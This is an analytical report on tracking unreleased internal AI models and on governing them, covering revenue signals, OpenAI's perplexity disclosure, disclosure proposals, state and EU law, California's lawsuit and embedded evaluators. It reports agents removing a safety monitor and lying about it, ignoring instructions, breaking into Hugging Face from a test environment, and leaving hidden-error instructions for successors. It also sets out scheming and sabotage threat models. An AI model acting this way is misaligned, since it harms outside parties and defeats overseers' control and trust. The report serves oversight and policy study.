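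Critics answered that the fast view doesn't imply anything about how much weaker AI will earn. This is a fair reply when revenue is $100 billion, which translation, customer support and programming could supply without any general system. It would be a much worse reply at $10 trillion, which is 85 times the revenue of autumn 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter, or about 4.7-fold if that pace held for a year. Even at that rate, reaching $10 trillion would take nearly three years, while the decisive developments in *AI 2027* take about one. If research sped up as much as that scenario assumes, most of the revenue that Christiano expected would not have time to appear.

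People outside the labs could see no warning in world output in 2026. Fewer than a quarter of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, and growth was far below 19 per cent. Kokotajlo was right on this narrower point, because anyone who waited for growth to speed up would have missed the revenue, the break-in at Hugging Face and the unreleased models.

### The signals one by one

The table covers the evidence outsiders usually rely on. The lags are rough estimates of the time between when a developer knows something and when the public can see it.

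| Signal | If the best models stay inside | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of released models | Much weaker | One to three months in 2026 |
| Time horizons | Weaker, unless evaluators get internal models | The same, plus time for testing |
| Product revenue | Weaker | Three months or more |
| Jobs | Much weaker | A year or more |
| Prices | Weaker for AI services, little changed for chips | Days for AI services |
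| Developers' hiring | Little changed | Months |
| Data-centre construction | Little changed | None; it comes a year or more early |
| Papers | Weaker, except for results that bring publicity | Months |
| Leaks | Possibly stronger | Weeks to months |
| Incident reports | Little changed if outsiders suffer harm | Days to months |

Outsiders can measure benchmark scores and time horizons only for models they can use. If developers began to hold back their best models for a year, both measures would keep rising as weaker models came out, and neither would show that the gap between internal and public models had widened.

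Revenue can mislead outsiders about a lab's progress in either direction. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in both September and November 2026, though it had an internal model that predicted text better than any it had released. Someone who followed only its sales might have concluded that progress had stalled. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, revenue instead triples during a year in which the leading company withholds its best models for months.

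Employment data are the slowest signal available to outsiders. An unreleased agent puts nobody out of work, except perhaps at the company that made it. Even after a release, firms take a long time to reorganise, and statisticians then need months to collect and publish the figures.

Developers announce the prices of their AI services, but a withheld model has no price. Rents for AI chips should be more informative, since a developer that wants more chips for research pushes rents up whether or not it releases anything. General price statistics are nearly useless for this purpose. If AI makes half of the goods in a fixed basket ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone, the basket costs 55 per cent of its old price. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket still costs about 50 per cent, so a thousandfold difference in what AI can do changes the figure by only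 about 5 percentage points.

Anyone can read an AI developer's job advertisements, whether or not it has released its latest models. If agents could do an engineer's whole job, the company that built them would probably be the first to stop recruiting engineers. But agents might also make each good researcher more valuable, in which case the company would hire faster.

Construction is the only early signal. Data centres need land, permits and power lines, which outsiders can see long before the chips arrive. But a building shows only how much computing power will exist, not whether the chips will serve customers or run experiments. Outsiders can't even assume that the owner will use the chips, since SpaceX rents chips to its rivals.

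Papers became a better guide to unreleased models in one field, mathematics, because OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted credit for new proofs. A company has no such reason to publish a better training method, and publishing it would help its rivals.

Leaks probably increase when staff disagree with their employer, as many at Anthropic and OpenAI did in November 2026. But those employees gave Axios no figure for how far ahead the unreleased models were. A developer can also reduce leaks by telling fewer people, as the fictional company OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in the scenario AI 2027.

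Outsiders are more likely to learn of an incident when it harms someone outside the lab. The July break-in at Hugging Face could hardly have stayed private, because the victim was an outside company. OpenAI said in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), but outsiders had little chance of discovering this themselves. Such reports are good evidence of how agents misbehave but weak evidence of how capable they are.

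These lags matter more as progress speeds up. At the rate METR estimated for Anthropic, a one-year lag covers nearly as much progress as two years did at the old pace.

### What developers publish about their own use

The indirect signals leave a gap that only the developers can fill, and two of them began to fill it in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports use the company's own data. Outsiders can check later reports against earlier ones and compare the spending figures with public prices, but they can't check whether OpenAI's classifier judged a task correctly.

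Anthropic's automation index, which Claude rates, is no easier to check from outside. The company's risk reports get a better outside check, because METR reviews them with access to internal material. But Anthropic cut so much from METR's October assessment that readers can see only that METR reached a conclusion and how confident it was, and must trust METR on the rest. Anthropic's prospectus is still the best source on the division of computing power.

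### OpenAI's perplexity scores

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores for its base models, which labs normally treat as a trade secret. Base models are models that have only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. The chart runs from GPT-3.5 through GPT-6.2 Astra to an internal model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the disclosure rare transparency from a closed lab and took the chart as support for the view in his title.

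To calculate the score, a developer shows the model text that it did not train on and records the probability p that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A score of 0 would mean perfect prediction. Raising e to the power of minus the score gives the typical probability assigned to the correct token, which makes the published figures easier to read.

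| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37 per cent | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40 per cent | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45 per cent | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47 per cent | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 per cent | Unknown, but Pachocki expects new ones |

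OpenAI admits that it may not be testing for the abilities in the last row, The Free Press Journal reports. In a footnote to the essay, OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in scores in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. This bears directly on the research feedback loop, but the company gave no breakdown that would let anyone test it.

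OpenAI measured the scores on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they have neither the code nor the base models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI concedes the sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4. If a new tokeniser merges two tokens, each with a loss of 0.9, into one, that token has a loss of 1.8 even though the model predicts the text just as well. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

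Even a correct perplexity curve can miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, which greatly increased what they could do. The essay acknowledges that reasoning does not lower perplexity.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress perplexity misses. He used models that anyone can download, so outsiders can calculate their perplexity, and compared the base models' perplexity with the finished models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a given perplexity, ability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. The result was similar for code, web text and other data. He is unsure whether it holds for closed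 developers, but if it does, a perplexity chart would not show about half of all progress.

Mint's *Explained* lists a further problem from Pachocki's essay, that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor were 0.6, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.4, the same improvement would remove only a sixth. Gains will look smaller as models approach the floor, even if each one increases ability more.

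Outsiders can't compare labs until other developers publish scores too, and even then the labs' different training and test data would complicate the comparison. Hindustan Times found no such scores from other developers, and The Vanguard USA found none that had agreed to OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity for shared limits. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to follow. He suggests that comparability can wait, since the change from one model to the next within a company matters most at first. That seems right for judging whether a lab is accelerating, though a trend inside one company doesn't show how far it is ahead of another.

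### What developers could disclose

Each company chooses what to publish. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a common list of disclosures. It would cover any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core systems, even if customers use the same model. They reject the narrower definition of internal deployment used by Stix and colleagues, arguing that most of the danger comes from what a model does inside the company, whoever else has it.

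Charnock and colleagues' first category is capabilities. A developer would explain how its internal models relate to its released ones, give their scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, say in broad terms where they are stronger, and report what share of its internal inference runs on them. Outsiders could use a shift of computing power towards internal use to judge how fast research is being automated, but rivals could use it to infer the company's strategy, including a new training run long before the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing after a short delay, giving relative rather than absolute figures, and sending the most sensitive numbers only to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

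Disclosures about usage would cover the tasks agents do, how long they work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These facts help outsiders judge how far an error or an act of sabotage could spread. But rivals could copy new uses, and a company whose agents run for days unsupervised would attract criticism. Public summaries could omit workflow details to make copying harder. Regulators could still find long unsupervised runs alarming, however they are summarized, and according to the paper this drawback would remain.

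For safety mitigations, the developer would describe its monitoring, how hard it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how its models score on tests for misalignment. Outside scrutiny has already helped in this area. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But thieves or a misaligned model could also exploit what the developer discloses. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that a company can usually describe the training methods that shape a model's behaviour safely, but should share details of the detectors meant to catch violations only with trusted outsiders.

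Governance covers forbidden uses, who has access, how staff report problems and how often the rules change. Anthropic, for example, spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for misalignment before allowing wide internal use. Publishing such rules lets outsiders see whether a company has thought about obvious dangers, such as a model altering its own weights. But a company that expects to publish its findings may avoid looking too closely at itself, and companies could use a rival's weaker rules to excuse their own.

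Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think place little burden on companies: which worrying behaviours a company monitors for and how it plans to respond, which abilities differ between its internal and public models, what safeguards are in place, and what share of training changes human experts review. The comparison of abilities would have helped most in estimating how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and for Anthropic that estimate required second-hand scores from an appendix. Charnock and colleagues want reports every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Reports tied to releases would miss work unrelated to the released model, and a model like Anthropic's Model 2 would never trigger a report.

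The proposal depends on companies telling the truth. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. But that could happen only if someone eventually learned the truth, and outsiders can't test these models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a more convincing check, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. However, it covered February and March 2026, so it predates the strongest models of that summer.

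### Would openness calm a race?

Developers' main objection to disclosure is that it helps their rivals. Anthropic gave this reason for cutting METR's report, and it has some merit, because a rival that learns which bottleneck Anthropic has removed knows where to look. But the objection is much weaker when a company discloses how much progress it made rather than how it made it. OpenAI published perplexity scores without the methods behind them. Its rivals learned something useful, that larger gains in pretraining were possible, but they still had to work out how to achieve them.

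A more serious concern is that disclosure could lead labs to race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company saw a competitor's research computing suddenly rise, it might feel forced to match it, although they expect this effect to be small overall. A rival's reaction depends on what it believed before. A lab that thought its competitor was a year ahead will relax on learning that the lead is seven weeks, while a lab that thought agents barely helped will hurry on learning that they help a great deal. If other labs had guessed as low as Ryan Greenblatt did for 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic probably gave them a reason to speed up.

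One proposal tries to remove the motive for racing instead of changing what rivals believe. It would require any lab that deploys a model internally to offer it to researchers at other labs too. If Anthropic were ahead in coding and Google DeepMind in scientific research, Anthropic could, without the rule, use its better coding model to catch up in science. Under the rule, DeepMind could use the same model with its own scientific data, so Anthropic would gain less from building it. Each lab would have less reason to automate research first and some reason to wait for others to do it. Labs already value exclusive access. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding agent in the run-up to GPT-5.

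Under this rule, a regulator would have to make sure that the version offered to rivals was as good as the one staff used and that the price was not prohibitive, but it would not have to decide which models are dangerous. Rivals' safety teams could also examine the models. An unreleased OpenAI research model led the break-in at Hugging Face, and other labs with access to it might have found its faults sooner.

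The proposal has a large short-term drawback, because lagging companies would immediately get better research tools and total progress could speed up. A slowdown would also be harder to agree on with more companies near the front. And the rule would weaken only one motive for building strong coding agents. Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came largely from selling them, so it would have had good reason to keep improving them even if every rival could use them as soon as its own staff could.

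## Oversight of models that are used before or without release

Most checks on AI models take place just before release. If a company's staff use a model for months before its release, or the company never releases it, those checks come late or not at all. Researchers pointed this out in early 2025, when the worry was mostly theoretical. In 2026 OpenAI's unreleased models caused trouble outside the company, and legislators, prosecutors and developers had to decide who should oversee such models.

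### Why a test before release comes too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a powerful model can harm people who never use it while it is still inside the company. Testing before release suits products that endanger the buyer, which is why carmakers crash-test new cars and toymakers look for parts that a child could choke on. It also works for AI when the danger comes from customers, such as criminals who ask a chatbot for help, but it can come too late to prevent harm from a model that the company is already using internally.

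METR describes three ways an unreleased model could cause harm. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it themselves. Employees could misuse it for practical or ideological reasons. Or an agent could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers the company doesn't control, and this could begin during training. A company can end the last two risks by switching the model off, but the risk of theft remains as long as it keeps the weights.

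METR wants companies to keep testing models before release, but to do much more at earlier stages. Companies would forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before most staff use it, and secure the weights of their existing models before building stronger ones. They would also publish their rules for internal use and protect whistleblowers. METR concedes that secrecy has some security value, since thieves are less likely to target a model they haven't heard of.

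In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research focused on two dangers. The first is loss of control through automated research. A company might use "scheming" agents, which secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. If these agents help to build the next model or do safety research on it, they can influence what it becomes while gaining access to more of the company's computers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, published in July 2026, describes how an agent could do subtle damage by altering a few numbers, hiding inconvenient results or steering researchers towards ideas that lead nowhere. Researchers would struggle to notice because they don't know in advance what an experiment should show.

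According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI found these instructions, so its monitoring worked in this case, but nobody knows how many such attempts developers miss.

The second danger is a hidden concentration of power. A company whose agents improved one another in private could gain abilities that no government or rival knew about, and Stix and colleagues think it could use them to weaken democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly. This would require a far longer internal lead than the one to three months that was usual in 2026. Loss of control could happen without any lead, because one badly behaved agent with access to the training code would be enough.

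Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in other industries, especially biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, where the law limits who may handle a substance long before anyone sells it. They recommend that AI companies test for scheming before internal use, vary staff access according to need, and set up a board to decide on internal deployment and a team to supervise it. Companies would also share key safety information with the government and agree emergency plans with it. In return, the government might offer help with security or energy supplies. The recommendations are all addressed to the companies, which makes them weaker, because a company under pressure from rivals can drop its own rules.

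### OpenAI's two disclosures in July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The company's existing release tests had not detected them. In one case the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI suspended access to the model, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and later restored access. Transformer calculated that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, which puts the incident no later than about 11 May. In May the company had publicised the same model's mathematical achievements without mentioning the misbehaviour.

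In the second, more serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. They ran on an unreleased model and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards.

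Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the attack on Hugging Face was like a new airplane crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers. The comparison fits METR's argument well, but an aircraft maker tests roughly the same plane that it will sell, whereas the AI model a lab uses internally can behave very differently from its public product. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI found its agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems when they ran with the safeguards of the public ChatGPT. A thorough test of the product would therefore have revealed little about the version that attacked Hugging Face.

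The earlier case is also encouraging, because OpenAI found faults through internal use that formal tests had missed, and it did so before any customer had the model. Limited use by staff can be a good way to test a model if the company watches closely and is willing to stop. OpenAI withdrew the model even though no law required it to and its researchers liked using it.

### State laws in America

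California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that addresses internal use to some extent. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reviewed the California and New York laws, European law and a federal bill, and found the two state laws nearly identical on internal use.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines deployment as giving a model to a third party, so a company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. But the law also requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal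 use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Staff whose job involves assessing or managing such risks can raise concerns anonymously, and the company must update them monthly on its investigation. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

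An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made the summaries public. Transformer reports that legislators dropped this requirement after companies objected, and that a single AI science adviser at the emergency office reviews what the companies send. The law sets no minimum standard for the summaries or for the safety measures they describe. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that outsiders had no way to know what was in the summaries.

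New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports is shorter than California's, and it has no whistleblower protections. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register with the state's financial regulator and renew every two years. The regulator can also issue more detailed rules, so it could eventually specify what a company's risk summary must contain. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

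Under Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in 2026, independent auditors will begin examining in January 2028 whether a company follows its own safety plan. They won't judge the plan's quality, so a company with a weak plan could pass more easily than one with a demanding plan.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | What it adds on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Confidential risk summaries, about every three months |
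| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | Similar summaries, registration, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed; audits from January 2028 | Auditors check the company against its own plan |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Disputed |

The July incidents show gaps in these laws. Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, judged that the attack on Hugging Face would apparently not have been reportable under any of the three state laws, because their reporting thresholds are so high. The review before "extensive" internal use might not have applied to the model that posted its results on GitHub either, since OpenAI describes its use at the time as limited. Neither the California nor the New York law defines "extensive", which could refer to the number of staff who use a model, the hours it runs or how much of the company's work depends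 on it.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

Whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment depends on how courts read a few articles that were not written with AI researchers' agents in mind. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, May 2026), a legal commentary, calls this an open question. Matteo Pistillo also helped write Apollo's primer.

The argument that the EU AI Act covers internal use begins with Article 2(1), which applies the act to companies that put an AI system "into service" in the EU. Article 3(11) says that this includes supplying a system "for own use". A developer that gives its staff in Dublin or Paris an agent it built seems to be doing this. Article 2(1) also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, which might extend the act to an agent in San Francisco whose work ends up in a European product.

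Two exceptions could exempt internal use. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. A developer might claim that all its internal use is development, but Kwon and Casper argue that the exception covers only what happens before any deployment, so it ends once staff rely on the system for real work. Article 2(6) excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, and a developer could argue that an automated AI researcher fits this description. Kwon and Casper think this exception is for work such as studying a deliberately flawed model to learn about safety, and that speeding up the development of a commercial product doesn't qualify. Their reading is plausible, but a company whose agents also write academic papers could dispute it.

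It is also unclear whether the rules for general-purpose models, which include the strictest safety duties, cover internal use. Article 2(1) applies them when a company places a model on the market and doesn't mention putting one into service. Under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An agent with access to a company's code and chips is such a system. But the same recital exempts a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The dispute would then be over whether developing a future product is "essential" to providing it.

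Even if the act applies to internal models, regulators would learn less about them than about released ones. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the act, companies write a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly get the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. Companies also have to reassess a model when its abilities or tools change materially, but they decide what counts as material.

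### What the laws miss, and the cost of fixing it

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws into three gaps. The scope is unclear, because a model that helps build its successor is both doing a job and taking part in research. Checks happen at fixed times, but staff can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools every day. And regulators depend on the companies for information, because no outside users can complain about an internal model and no outside researchers can test it.

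The second gap grows as progress speeds up. If abilities double every four months, a company's best model can be about 1.7 times as capable by the time the next quarterly summary is due (2^(3/4)). Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a company could train a model, use it heavily and replace it between two reports.

The third gap can keep a regulator from using its powers. Kwon and Casper's example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two American senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department would first have to know that a company had a model worth asking about, and if the company had never released it, the department would probably learn of it only through a leak or a whistleblower. New York's registration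 partly solves this problem, since the regulator will know which companies to ask, though not which models they have.

Each of Kwon and Casper's remedies has a drawback. A law could cover any model that does important work, has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls it. This targets the right models, but regulators would rely on companies to say what their models do. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it would catch some harmless models and miss a dangerous one that runs only briefly.

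A numerical limit would also need frequent updating. Suppose that the law applied once a lab had spent $10 million on running an agent, and that the lab's 1,000 researchers each used $600 worth of it a day, the median at OpenAI in August 2026. Staff could experiment with the agent for 17 days before the lab reached the limit. At October's median of $2,400 a day, they would have about four days.

To address the timing gap, Kwon and Casper suggest that a new ability, a new kind of task or a pattern of bad behaviour could trigger a fresh assessment, though companies might then train their models to score below the trigger. Alternatively, companies could keep continuous records for inspectors to examine. This suits the way internal models change, but it creates more work for companies and requires state inspectors who understand the records. Kwon and Casper mention American nuclear regulators,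 who station inspectors at power plants, and drug regulators, who see the plan of a clinical trial before it starts.

Giving regulators better information also has a drawback, because the evidence behind a risk summary can reveal how a company trains its models. A state could protect trade secrets with secure facilities and vetted staff, as it does for banks and drug companies. California is far from having such a system, with one adviser reading the summaries. More detailed reports would probably achieve little until the state had more people to read them.

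### California's lawsuit

Prosecutors can use existing laws against AI companies. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests its models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Neither ground depends on whether a company has released a model.

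Under the first, the state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested its models under strict control. Under the second, it argues that unsafe testing put outside businesses, institutions and internet users at risk, and that this harm outweighs the social value of the tests. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were attacks on other companies, but the complaint describes other cases that affected outsiders, including one in June in which OpenAI's models obtained private data from Australian government websites.

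OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Much of what California knows about the 80 cases came from OpenAI, and a company that sees its own disclosures in a complaint may disclose less next time unless the law requires it.

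The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. Counting each of the 80 cases as one violation would bring the penalties to $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company with about $50 billion of annualised revenue. Courts can count violations in other ways, but the order and the profits matter much more. The order could set rules for internal testing that no legislature has passed. No court had ruled on the claims by late November. Lawsuits like this also start only after something has gone wrong.

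### The White House accord and the evaluators' independence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Because the accord concerns a company's controls rather than its products, it can apply to models that are never released, which makes it broader than the transparency rules in the state laws. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

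In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more ambitious approach using embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its staff, unreleased models and records. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". Ordinary evaluators get a finished model for a few weeks, while embedded evaluators could watch a model during training, see how managers decided to use it and check whether the company followed its own rules.

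Anthropic moved first, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that the consulting company Accenture would test models and safeguards and assess alignment, with access comparable to an employee's. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators may see or how they should report. The deal isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators and that Accenture would work for other developers.

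Many researchers objected to the financial ties in this arrangement. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says that pooled or government funds should pay for such work in the long run. The two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions, which include having no other significant business with AI developers and accepting no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the first condition. It helps other firms adopt AI, so it could lose business if its evaluators reported that a partner's models were unsafe.

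METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it was discussing a role at Anthropic that METR itself would pay for. Even so, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people know enough to examine an AI lab, and those who do tend to know the people who work there. It is easier to keep evaluators financially independent of labs than socially independent, which is a good argument for a pooled fund.

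### What OpenAI's evaluators may see and publish

On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The organisations differ greatly in what they can do with this access.

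| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they meet |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
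| Goodfire | Examining the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment is the closest to the subject of its 2025 primer. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that hard tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

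Conversations with staff are subject to a stricter rule. If an engineer tells Apollo that an agent once switched off a monitor, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. A refusal would be a warning if OpenAI confirmed nearly everything else, but routine refusals wouldn't help readers tell a dangerous secret from an ordinary one.

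Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Restricting evaluators to an approved list of staff matters because outsiders often don't know what to ask about, and the person who does know may not be on the list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company has the final say over much of the investigation and gives each evaluator different terms.

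Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and called the evaluators good choices, but he noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work for OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Three safety researchers, including Mikita Balesni, a co-author of Apollo's primer, said the terms would make it easy to hide things. OpenAI had recently dismissed the three over how they shared information with outside safety researchers. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

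OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

Evaluators need time as well as access. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's report, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would take almost 1,200 hours, and three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144. The team gave much of the reading to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said these agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An evaluator with an employee's access to a company that runs thousands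 of agents would have the same difficulty every week.

### Do release rules keep models inside?

Some people worry that stricter rules for release would make matters worse, because a company could avoid them by keeping its best models for itself. A simple comparison shows when this would happen. Let R be the revenue that a release would bring and L the loss from letting rivals use the model. Let Cᵣ be the cost of complying with the rules if the company releases the model and Cᵢ the cost if it uses the model only internally. The company gains from a release when

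R − L > Cᵣ − Cᵢ

The rules affect the company's choice only through the difference between the two compliance costs. If the rules are equally strict for both kinds of use, the right-hand side is zero and they don't affect the choice. If they apply only to releases, the company will keep some models for internal use that it would otherwise have sold.

The tests themselves probably cost little, but delaying a release can be expensive. Suppose a model would earn $500 million a month for six months before a better one replaced it, and the company expects to lose $1 billion by sharing it with rivals. Releasing it immediately would bring a net gain of $2 billion. Each month of delay reduces that gain by $500 million, so after four months it reaches zero. If a rule caused a five-month delay, the company would never release the model, but its staff would use it throughout.

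Release rules have not yet led developers to keep models internal, though future rules might. No American law required approval for a release in 2026, and developers withheld models for their own reasons. In June 2026 OpenAI suggested mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before public release, but regulators would not be able to block a release, according to CSO Online (2026). Evaluation without a veto would probably cause only short delays, so it wouldn't lead developers to keep many models internal. But the government would learn nothing from it about models that developers never meant to release.

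Altman and Pachocki of OpenAI also argue for releasing models widely, writing that the safer future is one where many people have power over AI and can build defences together (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). They compare AI with cars, which became safer through better roads and seat-belt laws while people kept driving. Wide release does let thousands of outsiders find faults, and it reduces the danger of one company holding abilities that nobody else has. But it also gives criminals the same tools, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the conclusion because it sells AI.

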